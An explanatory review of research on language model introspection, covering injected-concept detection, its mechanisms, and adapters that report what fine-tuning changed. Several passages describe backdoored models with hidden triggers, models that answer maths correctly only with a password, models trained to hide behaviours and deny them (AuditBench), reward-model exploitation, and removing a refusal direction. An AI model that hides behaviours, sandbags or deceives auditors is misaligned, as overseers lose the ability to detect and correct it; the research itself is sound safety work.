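A bias toward answering yes or no can't raise a model's score if the question is where a concept was injected. Hahami and colleagues showed models ten numbered sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one of them, and asked which sentence had received it. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the average. At the best layer and injection strength, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights always chose the right sentence. Averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, they were right only 14% and 17% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

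The 8-billion-weight model, whose "yes" answers had shown only bias, therefore had some information about the injection that the usual question did not bring out. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three models could pick out which of ten positions had the injected concept more often than chance. They could not do this with random vectors of the same length. They also did poorly when the experimenters wrote the concept word at that position instead of injecting it, so the models were not just looking for a word that stood out. The 300 concepts were those that had worked best in an earlier round, so the accuracy is higher than it would be for concepts in general.

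### Training models to report injections

Lindsey had suggested that a small amount of training might make models much better at these tasks. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Rivera, 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-7B, which has 32 layers. Rivera added αv at layer 20, where v is a concept vector scaled to length one and α is the injection strength. The vector was added only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward while it wrote the answer. Training used a LoRA adapter, 40 concepts, four strengths and five wordings of the question. Half of the examples had no injection, and the correct response to those was to deny that there was one.

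Before training, the model reported an injection in 3 of 240 injected trials and in 4 of 60 control trials, so it was more likely to report one when there was none. It named the right concept once. Rivera then tested the trained model on 20 concepts that were not used in training. At the lowest strength, α = 40, it detected and named 17 of them (85%). At α = 100, it detected 95% of injections but named only 55%, partly because it got stuck repeating "I detect". Over all four strengths, it was right in 56 of 80 trials.

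The trained model had no false positives in 60 control trials. Because the prompts never mention a concept, the trials without an injection only repeated a few prompts, so they provide little evidence of how the model would behave in other conversations. Rivera argues that the model meets Lindsey's first three conditions but does not claim that it meets the fourth, since it may have learned only to translate a vector at a certain position into a noun. Activation oracles learn much the same skill, describing a vector added at a placeholder token.

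Hahami and colleagues trained models to locate the injected sentence instead. The accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion weights rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and injection strengths. Training it with random noise in place of concept vectors raised its accuracy only to 14.9%. The 8-billion-weight model improved less, from 16.8% to 28.3%. The smaller model also got better at judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task it had not trained on, but its accuracy of 48% was still slightly below chance.

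Singh and colleagues cite a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights that detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. They object that such training may install a mechanism for this one task instead of revealing an ability the model already had. An installed mechanism might be good enough for a developer who only wants a model to flag tampering with its activations, provided the mechanism also works on vectors unlike those used in training.

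## What produces the reports of injected concepts

When a model answers "Yes, I detect a thought about bread", the "yes" and the "bread" may have different causes. The injected vector might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, disrupt it enough to make it less confident in "no", or trigger a general mechanism for detecting anything unusual. The model might get "bread" by reading the concept from its earlier activations, or the vector might simply make that word likely when the model names the concept. The most useful evidence comes from models not trained to report injections.

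### A push toward "yes"

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) followed Lindsey's procedure with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's "yes" answers showed only bias, yet it named the injected concept 20% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1. The rate alone therefore cannot rule out bias.

In *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan extended the test for bias to 14 open models. Sridharan took each model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" and measured how much an injection changed this gap on the question about injected thoughts, then subtracted the change on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The result averaged 0.013 across the models, which is indistinguishable from zero. Individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14, so a few did respond more to the question about themselves.

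Lindsey had found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, but counting answers can miss a large change in z. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Raising z by 4 increases this probability from 5% to 73% if z starts at −3, but only from 0.005% to 0.25% if it starts at −10. A model that starts with a very low probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the Earth is flat will therefore still answer "no" after the same increase.

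Sridharan's explanation is that an injection raises the entropy of the model's predictions, which spreads them out and moves z toward zero from either side. On questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, injections moved several models toward "no", which a simple push toward "yes" would not explain. Other models moved further toward "yes", but the pattern became clearer when Sridharan sorted the questions by their initial z.

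Raised entropy probably explains some "yes" answers. But it can only bring z to zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so it cannot explain detection rates far above 50%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. The model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and had no false positives.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction w. If it did, a vector v would change z by w · v and the opposite vector would change it by −w · v, so at most one of them could trigger a "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. This counts against a single "yes" direction, but not against raised entropy, which could also act in both directions.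 Random noise is a better test of the entropy explanation. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vector with noise of the same length, the probability of "yes" barely changed. A disturbance of that size is therefore not enough to produce a "yes", although a concept vector may disturb the later layers more than noise does.

Lederman and Mahowald used control questions much closer to the original question. They asked Qwen3-235B whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which suggests a bias toward "yes" specific to this kind of prompt. Even at layer 30, one of the best layers, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials and said Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%.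 It reported its own injections more often than that, so it does detect some of them, but fewer than the raw hit rate implies.

The results also depend on the settings. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, while Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected up to 32% of injections. They kept only injection strengths of 7 to 10 for this model because it detected too few of the weaker injections.

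### Where the name comes from

In the original procedure, the vector is still active when the model writes "the thought is about", so it makes the word for the injected concept likely to come next. Sridharan calls this concept leakage. To test whether models recognise the concept, Sridharan asked them about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

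A member of Pearson-Vogel's group replied that Sridharan had left the vector on while the models answered, which adds noise and makes it impossible to separate leakage from recognition. In the group's own experiment, Qwen had picked several concepts from a list after the vector was turned off. Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept remains, but doubt that the model recognises it as injected. The remaining information may just make the model more likely to pick one item on the list.

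When the vector was switched off at the end of the prompt, Qwen3-235B detected injections about as often as when it stayed on. It mentioned the right concept much less often after injections at layers 50 to 90, but the drop was not significant for layers 20 to 40. Leakage during the answer therefore explains much of the correct mentions after late injections, but not after early ones.

Other results separate detection from naming. Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer, but its rate of correct naming did not exceed 14% at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald then replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4, without causing false positives.

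The wrong names also carry little information about the injection. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", a word it gives 97% of the time when asked to "name a word". The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts, and in Llama they were also more common words. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for layer 35. This delay is evidence that the model starts from a default guess and the vector sometimes overrides it. The "yes" was often the first word, but that is weaker evidence because the question asks for it first.

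### A default "no" that an injection switches off

To find the components responsible for detection, Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers and replaced the output of each later component with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%, while replacing whole attention layers had little effect.

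Macar and colleagues then studied the MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP using a large dictionary of features. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No". The most important gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection grows stronger, whichever way the vector points. When they reset the top 200 gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a run without an injection produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials. Changing the 200 features that most promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect, which is further evidence that the injection does not push the model directly toward "yes".

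What turns the gates down is a much larger group of features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. Each responds more strongly the further the activation moves in one particular direction. The proposed mechanism can be written in simplified form as

g = max(0, b − Σ c_i · max(0, u_i · v))

Here g is the activity of a gate, b is its level without an injection, v is the injected vector, u_i is the direction that carrier i responds to, and c_i is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate. Both v and −v can lower g because the hundreds of thousands of carriers respond to many different directions. Removing all the carriers that suppress the main gate roughly doubled its activity during an injection.

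Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions. The gate receives only their weighted sum, so it cannot distinguish which carriers were active. A model can therefore detect an injection without being able to name the concept. The concept can still reach the output by another route. When Macar and colleagues wrote the "yes" for the model and asked it to complete the sentence, resetting the gates lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

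In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou and colleagues found a similar division in the three smaller models that had to locate an injection among ten tokens or say there was none. A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads, affected whether the model reported a position. One or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. In one test, they copied the 32 heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different token. The models named the token from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the token from the other run in 3% to 5%.

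One study identified parts of the model itself, whereas the other used a transcoder, which only approximates the model's computation and may not match it. The studies found different components, but they also used different tasks. One task was to report a position, which requires attention to carry information from the token at that position to the answer. Both studies fit Lindsey's suggestion that models have several narrow circuits for different introspective tasks instead of one general mechanism.

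### What post-training adds

Gemma's base model, which has only been pretrained, reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not a concept had been injected. Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training, to look for the stage that changes this. Fine-tuning on example answers did not help. The first version to detect injections with almost no false positives came after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse.

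They then repeated the DPO step themselves, starting from the version before DPO and using 5,000 pairs. A negative number in the table means the model reported injections more often when there was none than when there was one.

| Further training | Hits minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the better answers only | −13.5 |
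| DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 |

Training on pairs of better and worse answers from any one domain was enough, even though none of the pairs were about injections. Comparing the answers seems to teach the model when to say "no". Consistent with this, the gates' characteristic response is much weaker in Gemma's base model.

Base models have information about injections. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation into one of nine sentences. The base version of OLMo 3 32B picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when they moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6. The question assumed an injection had occurred, so the model did not have to decide whether to say "no". Early in pretraining, when the model was still guessing, a linear probe could already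 find the sentence 98.3% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. Any transformer spreads traces of a strong injection to later tokens, so a model can find the right sentence without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which may suppress correct reports. A single direction in activation space controls much of a chat model's tendency to refuse requests. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, the model detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, and both detected and named 24.1%, up from 4.6%. The false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues call this increase modest, but if one conversation in 100 contained an injection, only about 8% of the altered model's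 "yes" answers would be correct.

Macar and colleagues got a larger effect from a gentler change. They trained one vector on 400 concepts and added it to the output of the MLP at layer 29 in every run. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate of both detecting the injection and correctly naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, still with no false positives. Because the vector is the same in every run, it cannot contain information about whether a concept was injected or which one it was. The model must already have had that information, and the vector seems mainly to make the model more likely to report it.

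### Altered activations or an unusual state

A model that reports an injection whenever it detects anything unusual would pass Lindsey's test, because the only unusual trials are those with an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials when the only other option was to report nothing. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version, although its results in the simpler version had largely matched Lindsey's.

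This is strong evidence that the reports do not specifically identify interventions on activations. It is weaker evidence that the models notice nothing about their own state, since a model told to be obsessed with bread may really be in an unusual state. A model could also have passed these trials by reading the instruction in its prompt, and part of the failure may come from misunderstanding the task.

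Whether an anomaly detector counts as introspection depends partly on the definition of introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that it counts if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues, who use a stricter definition, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length, and nobody would call that self-monitoring. The circuit in Gemma is more sophisticated because what counts as normal depends on the prompt, but it doesn't clearly require the kind of representation Singh and colleagues have in mind.

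### Which states can be put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied the naming step in Claude. They measured how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Multiplying J_ℓ by the output matrix W_U gives one direction for each vocabulary token. A token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token at some point. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these directions, typically up to 25, the J-space.

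They made concept vectors as Lindsey had and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same length and injected each into Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it read the question. The J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often as the pure word directions, while the remainder produced few even at several times the strength. The remainder had almost no effect when they also stopped it from reactivating the concept in the J-space.

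Some of this happens because the researchers chose directions that make particular words more likely. But if that were the whole explanation, the injected word would be more likely throughout the answer. When they injected "lightning", Claude wrote it only where it had to name the thought. Without an injection, Claude's most likely guess was "elephant", which was already active in the J-space while Claude read the question. A default guess can therefore reflect something in the activations that nobody injected.

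A model may fail to report a state even if a probe can decode it at the point where the answer forms. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed models' behaviour and that models could be trained to name without error. Without that training, models reported the states no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

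A correct report may also come from a different representation than the one that drives the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of a fixed width. When Claude continued a passage, it broke the lines in the right place, although no numbers appeared in its J-space. When they asked for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude correctly answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but not where Claude broke its lines. Claude's correct answer therefore did not describe how it decides where to break a line. A report that detects an injection and sometimes names the right concept explains even less, because it leaves out every step between the injected concept and what the model does with it.

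## Describing what fine-tuning changed in the weights

An injected vector has no further effect once the experimenter stops adding it. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and developers often want to know what it taught a model beyond what they intended. A model cannot look up its weights, but it runs on them. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a weight difference ΔW to a matrix W. For an input x, the layer then passes on

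(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

When fine-tuning adds ΔW to a layer's weights, later layers receive the extra term ΔWx on every prompt, including questions about the model. The change can therefore affect the model's answer even though ΔW never appears in the prompt. A reader given ΔW as data has to work out what a network would do with it, whereas the fine-tuned model already does that computation when it runs.

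### Habits that the training data never named

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could sometimes describe habits that their training examples showed but never named. This ability is called behavioural self-awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could state that its code was insecure.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests on open models. For one test, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. They then told the model it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asked which way. All its answers to such questions counted as self-aware, compared with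 82% for a model trained to write insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two models trained to manipulate a user into saying a secret word. Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the answers changed.

Much smaller adapters worked almost as well. With an inner width of 1, a LoRA adapter consists of one column b and one row a, so

ΔWx = b(a · x)

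This adapter can only add a multiple of b, whatever the input. If a · x hardly varies, the adapter acts like a roughly constant steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA fine-tuning often has this effect, pushing the model toward a general concept in every context. When Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapters with trained steering vectors, the scores were 100% for risk, 87% for insecure code, and 66% and 61% for the secret words.

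The vector that makes the model choose risky lotteries is still there when someone asks about its preferences, which explains how a habit can reach a self-report. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such reports rely partly on a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. But a vector for risk would also make the word "risk" more likely in any answer about preferences, so the model could give the right answer without detecting anything about itself. The vectors were also specific to each habit. Only about 20% of answers about code counted as self-aware with the risk vector, and about 11% of answers about risk did with the code vector. We would expect this if each vector carries its own concept and none switches on a general ability to describe oneself.

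Models do much worse at stating a trigger, a word or phrase that must be present for a trained behaviour to appear. Betley and colleagues found that their models could not do it. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour does not automatically learn to name the trigger when given the behaviour. Adding reversed training examples had helped with simple triggers on large models, but it made almost no difference for two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning did work, with the model earning a reward when a trigger it proposed set off the behaviour in a test. A model can succeed at this by trial and error, so its success is not evidence that it could have reported the trigger from its weights alone.

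Outside such experiments, models that haven't been trained to describe themselves mostly give generic self-descriptions. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models gave consistent answers about themselves when asked repeatedly, but different models gave similar answers, and a model's answers predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. The models may be repeating what their training text says about AI assistants, since nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

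### One adapter for many weight differences

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, therefore trained models to give these reports. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, has three steps:

1. Choose a label y_i, such as a topic, and have a language model write conversations that fit it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these conversations to get a changed model M_i, and repeat this for thousands of labels.
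3. Train a single LoRA adapter A that, when added to any of the changed models, makes it answer a fixed question q with its own label.

The third step minimises

loss = −average over i of log P(y_i | q, M_i with A added)

The question is the same for every model, so only the weight difference can reveal which label is correct. Text inversion cannot help because there is no source text to recover.

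Goel and colleagues used two settings. In the first, they fine-tuned 4,760 models to have hidden topics and kept 100 for testing. One model, for example, brought up basketball only when a message began with a code starting with 432. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code. In the second setting, they fine-tuned each of 8,860 models on 100 short news stories that expanded on a single headline. The model then had to state the headline, which it had never seen. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

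| | Topics, Qwen3 4B | Topics, Gemma 3 4B | Headlines, Qwen3 4B | Headlines, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When another model guessed the topic from Qwen3 4B's replies to twenty ordinary questions, its guesses scored only 1.38. When the questions included the secret code, the guesses were about as good as the adapter's. For headlines, the adapter also did better than asking the changed model for a news story and having another model summarise it.

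Within each setting, the method is fairly robust. An adapter trained on one kind of trigger still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character. The method also worked on higher-rank LoRA changes and, less reliably, on models whose weights had all changed. It does not transfer between settings, since an adapter trained on topics does about as well on headlines as no adapter. It also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right for each of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be like finding a program's password, which can be much harder than finding out what the program does once the password is entered.

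It remains open whether the adapter interprets weights or activations, but the equation at the start of this section suggests the latter. The adapter receives only the effects of ΔWx on the residual stream, never ΔW itself, so in practice it learns to describe changed activations.

### More kinds of behaviour, and false reports

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept this design but used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and much more varied behaviours. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including models that play harmful roles and models that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. They also added a DPO stage that trains the adapter to give accurate reports rather than invented ones. They consider the larger model the most important of these three changes. Across Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports on new behaviours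 from the training categories rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and then to deny them. An investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. This is a much harder test of generalisation than Goel and colleagues had tried, though the adapter's lead over the next-best tool is modest.

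The reports often describe what a model does but not when or why it does it. Shenoy and colleagues tested models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, most of these models reported that they didn't refuse harmful requests, but none mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit errors in a reward model. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the aim that connected them.

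The adapter is also better at describing a change than at describing the starting model. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the starting model already had the behaviour, the rate was 8% to 10%, compared with 0% without an adapter. This is some of the more direct evidence that a model can learn to describe its existing weights and not only a recent change to them.

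False reports are the main weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, it tends to report some of them anyway. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an adapter of this type on eight versions of Qwen3 14B. They counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers was right. The success rate was 100% for a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and 0% for one that switched to French after a trigger. At least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other behaviour. The 100% rate may be inflated, because the French-phrase model was probably in the adapter's training set.

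Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a new adapter for each model and needs the data used to fine-tune that model. They subtract the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on the fine-tuning prompts, then train the adapter to keep the resulting direction active while the model describes itself. Across the eight models, the average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the general adapter, and false reports of behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of all answers.

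Since this method uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might only repeat what is in the data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at five points during the training of the model that switches to French. The success rate was at most 8% while the model had barely learned the habit and above 50% once it had largely learned it. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned from the data.

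### Imprint Reader

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, reversed the arrangement. Instead of adding a reporting adapter to each changed model, they add each weight change to a single trained model, the Reader. Both start as copies of Qwen3 14B, so every weight in the change has a matching weight in the Reader. If θ_R is the Reader's weights and Δθ is a weight change, the model that answers the question has the weights

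θ_R + Δθ

The researchers made 8,592 weight changes that each taught the model a fact and another 8,592 that each taught it a behaviour. They kept a fact only if the model could answer questions about it after the change but not before. Training updates only θ_R and leaves Δθ fixed, with the correct description as the target. The prompt is a general request to say what has changed, with no hint about the content. To discourage invented reports, an eighth of the training examples add no change and another eighth add random noise. In both cases, the Reader learns to answer that it has nothing to report.

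The Reader did poorly on new changes. It gave at least one correct description in 100 attempts for only 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Even these figures overstate how well the method works. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 100 would be right 63% of the time. A user would also have to pick the correct description out of the hundred.

The Reader gets some information from the weights. The correct description's log-probability was higher when the matching weight change was added than when a different change of the same type was added, by an average of 0.1255 per token. For a 20-token description, that makes the correct text about 12 times as likely, which is far too little to find it among all possible facts. Diff Interpretation Tuning did far better on its own tests, but each of its adapters only had to give one kind of answer.

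Chen and colleagues found another use for this weak signal. Someone writes a description b of the change they want, such as having learned to refuse harmful requests. The gradient g of −log P(b) with respect to the Reader's weights then shows which small change would make the Reader more likely to describe itself that way. They apply this change to the original model, in selected rows of its matrices:

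θ_new = θ_original − αg

Here α sets the size of the edit. The method does not need examples of the behaviour or require the Reader to find the right description on its own.

A safety experiment used the gradient to choose 0.5% of the rows and set them to zero. The original model refused 57.9% of harmful prompts. The refusal rate rose to 64.1% when the target was to keep refusing and fell to 55.4% when the target was to refuse less. Gradients from an untrained copy of Qwen did not separate the two targets, so training the Reader made a difference. The effects are small, though, and the experiment identified refusals using a list of fixed phrases.

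Editing the model's weights with the equation above, based on a description of careful working methods, raised its overall score on a tool-use benchmark from 41.69% to 44.60%. Putting such a description in the prompt instead gave 42.75%. The gain on the MATH-500 benchmark was 0.2 percentage points, or one problem out of 500. The main results for tool use and maths do not include a comparison with gradients from an untrained copy, so it is less clear that the Reader was needed for these gains. In all these experiments, people chose the target and a gradient determined the edit, so the model did not plan the changes to its own weights.

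### Reading an adapter from outside

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, took the other route and trained a separate network to classify LoRA adapters from their numbers, without running the model they modify. The main difficulty is that many pairs of factors B and A give the same product BA, and only the product affects the model. Here is a small example with an inner width of 1:

| B (column) | A (row) | BA, row by row |
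|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 3, 1 | (6, 2), (12, 4) |
| 1, 2 | 6, 2 | (6, 2), (12, 4) |
| 2, 4 | 3, 2 | (6, 4), (12, 8) |

The first two adapters change the model in the same way, although their files contain different numbers. The third file differs from the first in only one number but has a different effect on the model. Any invertible matrix G gives an equivalent pair, because (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA. A network that reads the raw factors may therefore learn arbitrary details of how a training run split the product.

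Han and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which writes the product as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. In each term, u and v are directions of length 1 and σ is a strength. The first two rows of the table both have σ = √200, u = (1, 2)/√5 and v = (3, 1)/√10. The classifier receives σ, u and v instead of B and A.

This worked well for some properties. For adapters to an image model, the classifier identified attributes of the faces in the training data with an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. For adapters to Llama 3.2 3B trained on text expressing particular emotions, the AUC was only 0.61. The classifier also predicted how accurately Llama models with other adapters would answer science questions, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.29 for a simple network given the raw factors. But it can only choose among labels or predict a score, so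 it can't produce a written description of what an adapter does. The ambiguity doesn't affect a model that runs with the adapter, because the model computes BAx, which is the same for every equivalent pair.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, compared the two routes on one task. They used a network to convert each document that teaches a model a skill, such as how to review code, into a LoRA adapter for Qwen3 8B. They then tried to recover the documents for 37 new skills from the adapters. Running the model with a skill's adapter and a second small adapter, trained to make it write the document, recovered 39% of the key instructions. This rose to 44% when the model also received keywords and similar instructions found from the weights. With the wrong skill's adapter, both versions recovered less than 2%.

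Methods that only read the weights recovered at most about 23%. One of them did equally well with the wrong adapter, so it had learned to write plausible instructions without using the weights much. Another recovered 22%, and its score did depend on having the right adapter. Identifying the skill was much easier than describing it. A separate encoder that read summaries of the weights picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 skills.

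However, the adapters in these tests came from training that stored the document's text. Most fine-tuning teaches a model to behave in a certain way without training it to write out the instructions. For adapters of that kind, the trained writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions. Swadha and colleagues instead had an agent run the original and adapted models on the same tasks and write instructions based on where they differed. In a text-based game of household tasks, these instructions gave a model 58% to 71% of the improvement the adapter provided, but the agent inferred them from the models' behaviour rather than their weights.

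## Reading raw weights as numbers

Unlike a classifier, a language model given a network's weights as text can describe the network in any words, but it has to work out what the network does from the numbers alone.

### A network worked by hand

Suppose a file lists eight weights for a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

W_in = (1, 1), (1, 1); b = (0, −1); W_out = (1, −2)

Written out, the network computes

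h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If each input is 0 or 1, we can check all four cases. The last two columns show the output with different output weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. If the output weights were 1 and −1, it would output 1 when at least one input is on. If they were 0 and 1, it would output 1 only when both inputs are on. All three versions have the same first layer, so someone who reads only that layer learns that both inputs matter equally, but not what the network computes from them.

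The work of reading raw weights grows quickly with the size of the network. Each hidden unit is either active or outputs zero, and for any pattern of active units the network reduces to a linear formula. Two units allow at most four patterns, while 32 units allow up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Reading a larger network therefore requires finding structure that makes most of these cases irrelevant.

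The weights also don't show what the inputs mean. The inputs could be the two switches of a staircase light, or two sensors in an alarm that goes off when they disagree. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the reader must find out what the inputs represent from another source or guess.

### Training a model to do the arithmetic

In 2024, Bau Lab noted that most networks trained to read other networks' weights predicted properties such as training settings and test performance. The system in *Weight Oracles* instead learned to carry out the target network's calculation. Its reader, Qwen 2.5 3B, received the weights as vectors rather than printed numbers. Each target was a one-layer transformer with about 2,000 weights, excluding embedding tables, and had learned a random assignment of tokens to ten classes. The reader saw a new target at every training step, so it could not memorise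 any of them.

The basic skill is computing a dot product, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. In the small network above, x₁ + x₂ is the dot product of the inputs with the weights (1, 1). The reader's accuracy on a simple dot-product task stayed near chance for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. The reader never learned the task without a marker on each vector showing which matrix the numbers came from.

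When the reader had to compute a whole MLP step in one forward pass, its accuracy stopped improving at 45%. An MLP adds its output to the vector h it receives, and a classifier that used only h would score 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut instead of learning to use the weight matrices.

Kabra and colleagues therefore gave the reader one multiplication per forward pass and left the remaining steps, including the nonlinear function, to ordinary code. The reader first learned to find the largest entry of a product, then to output the whole product, then to do so for the attention matrices, and finally to work with real trained transformers. It predicted the outputs of new targets with 99% accuracy, using five forward passes for each forward pass of the target.

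The accuracy matters only as evidence that a language model can learn to use weights supplied as vectors, since code could have done the multiplications exactly. The reader did not learn to combine the products into a function, which was the step that distinguished the three versions of the small network. Predicting an output for a given input is also different from describing what the network does.

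Kabra and colleagues then trained a reader to answer 17 questions about weights, such as whether a network had dead neurons. Its training included networks with harmless defects but none with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In tests on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the reader's AUC was 0.93 for a standard backdoor and 0.81 for a mix of four kinds. On the standard kind within the mix, a hand-made statistic did slightly better than the reader, scoring 0.93 against 0.89. The statistic fell to about chance when the trigger bypassed the attention weights it measured, while the reader scored 0.74.

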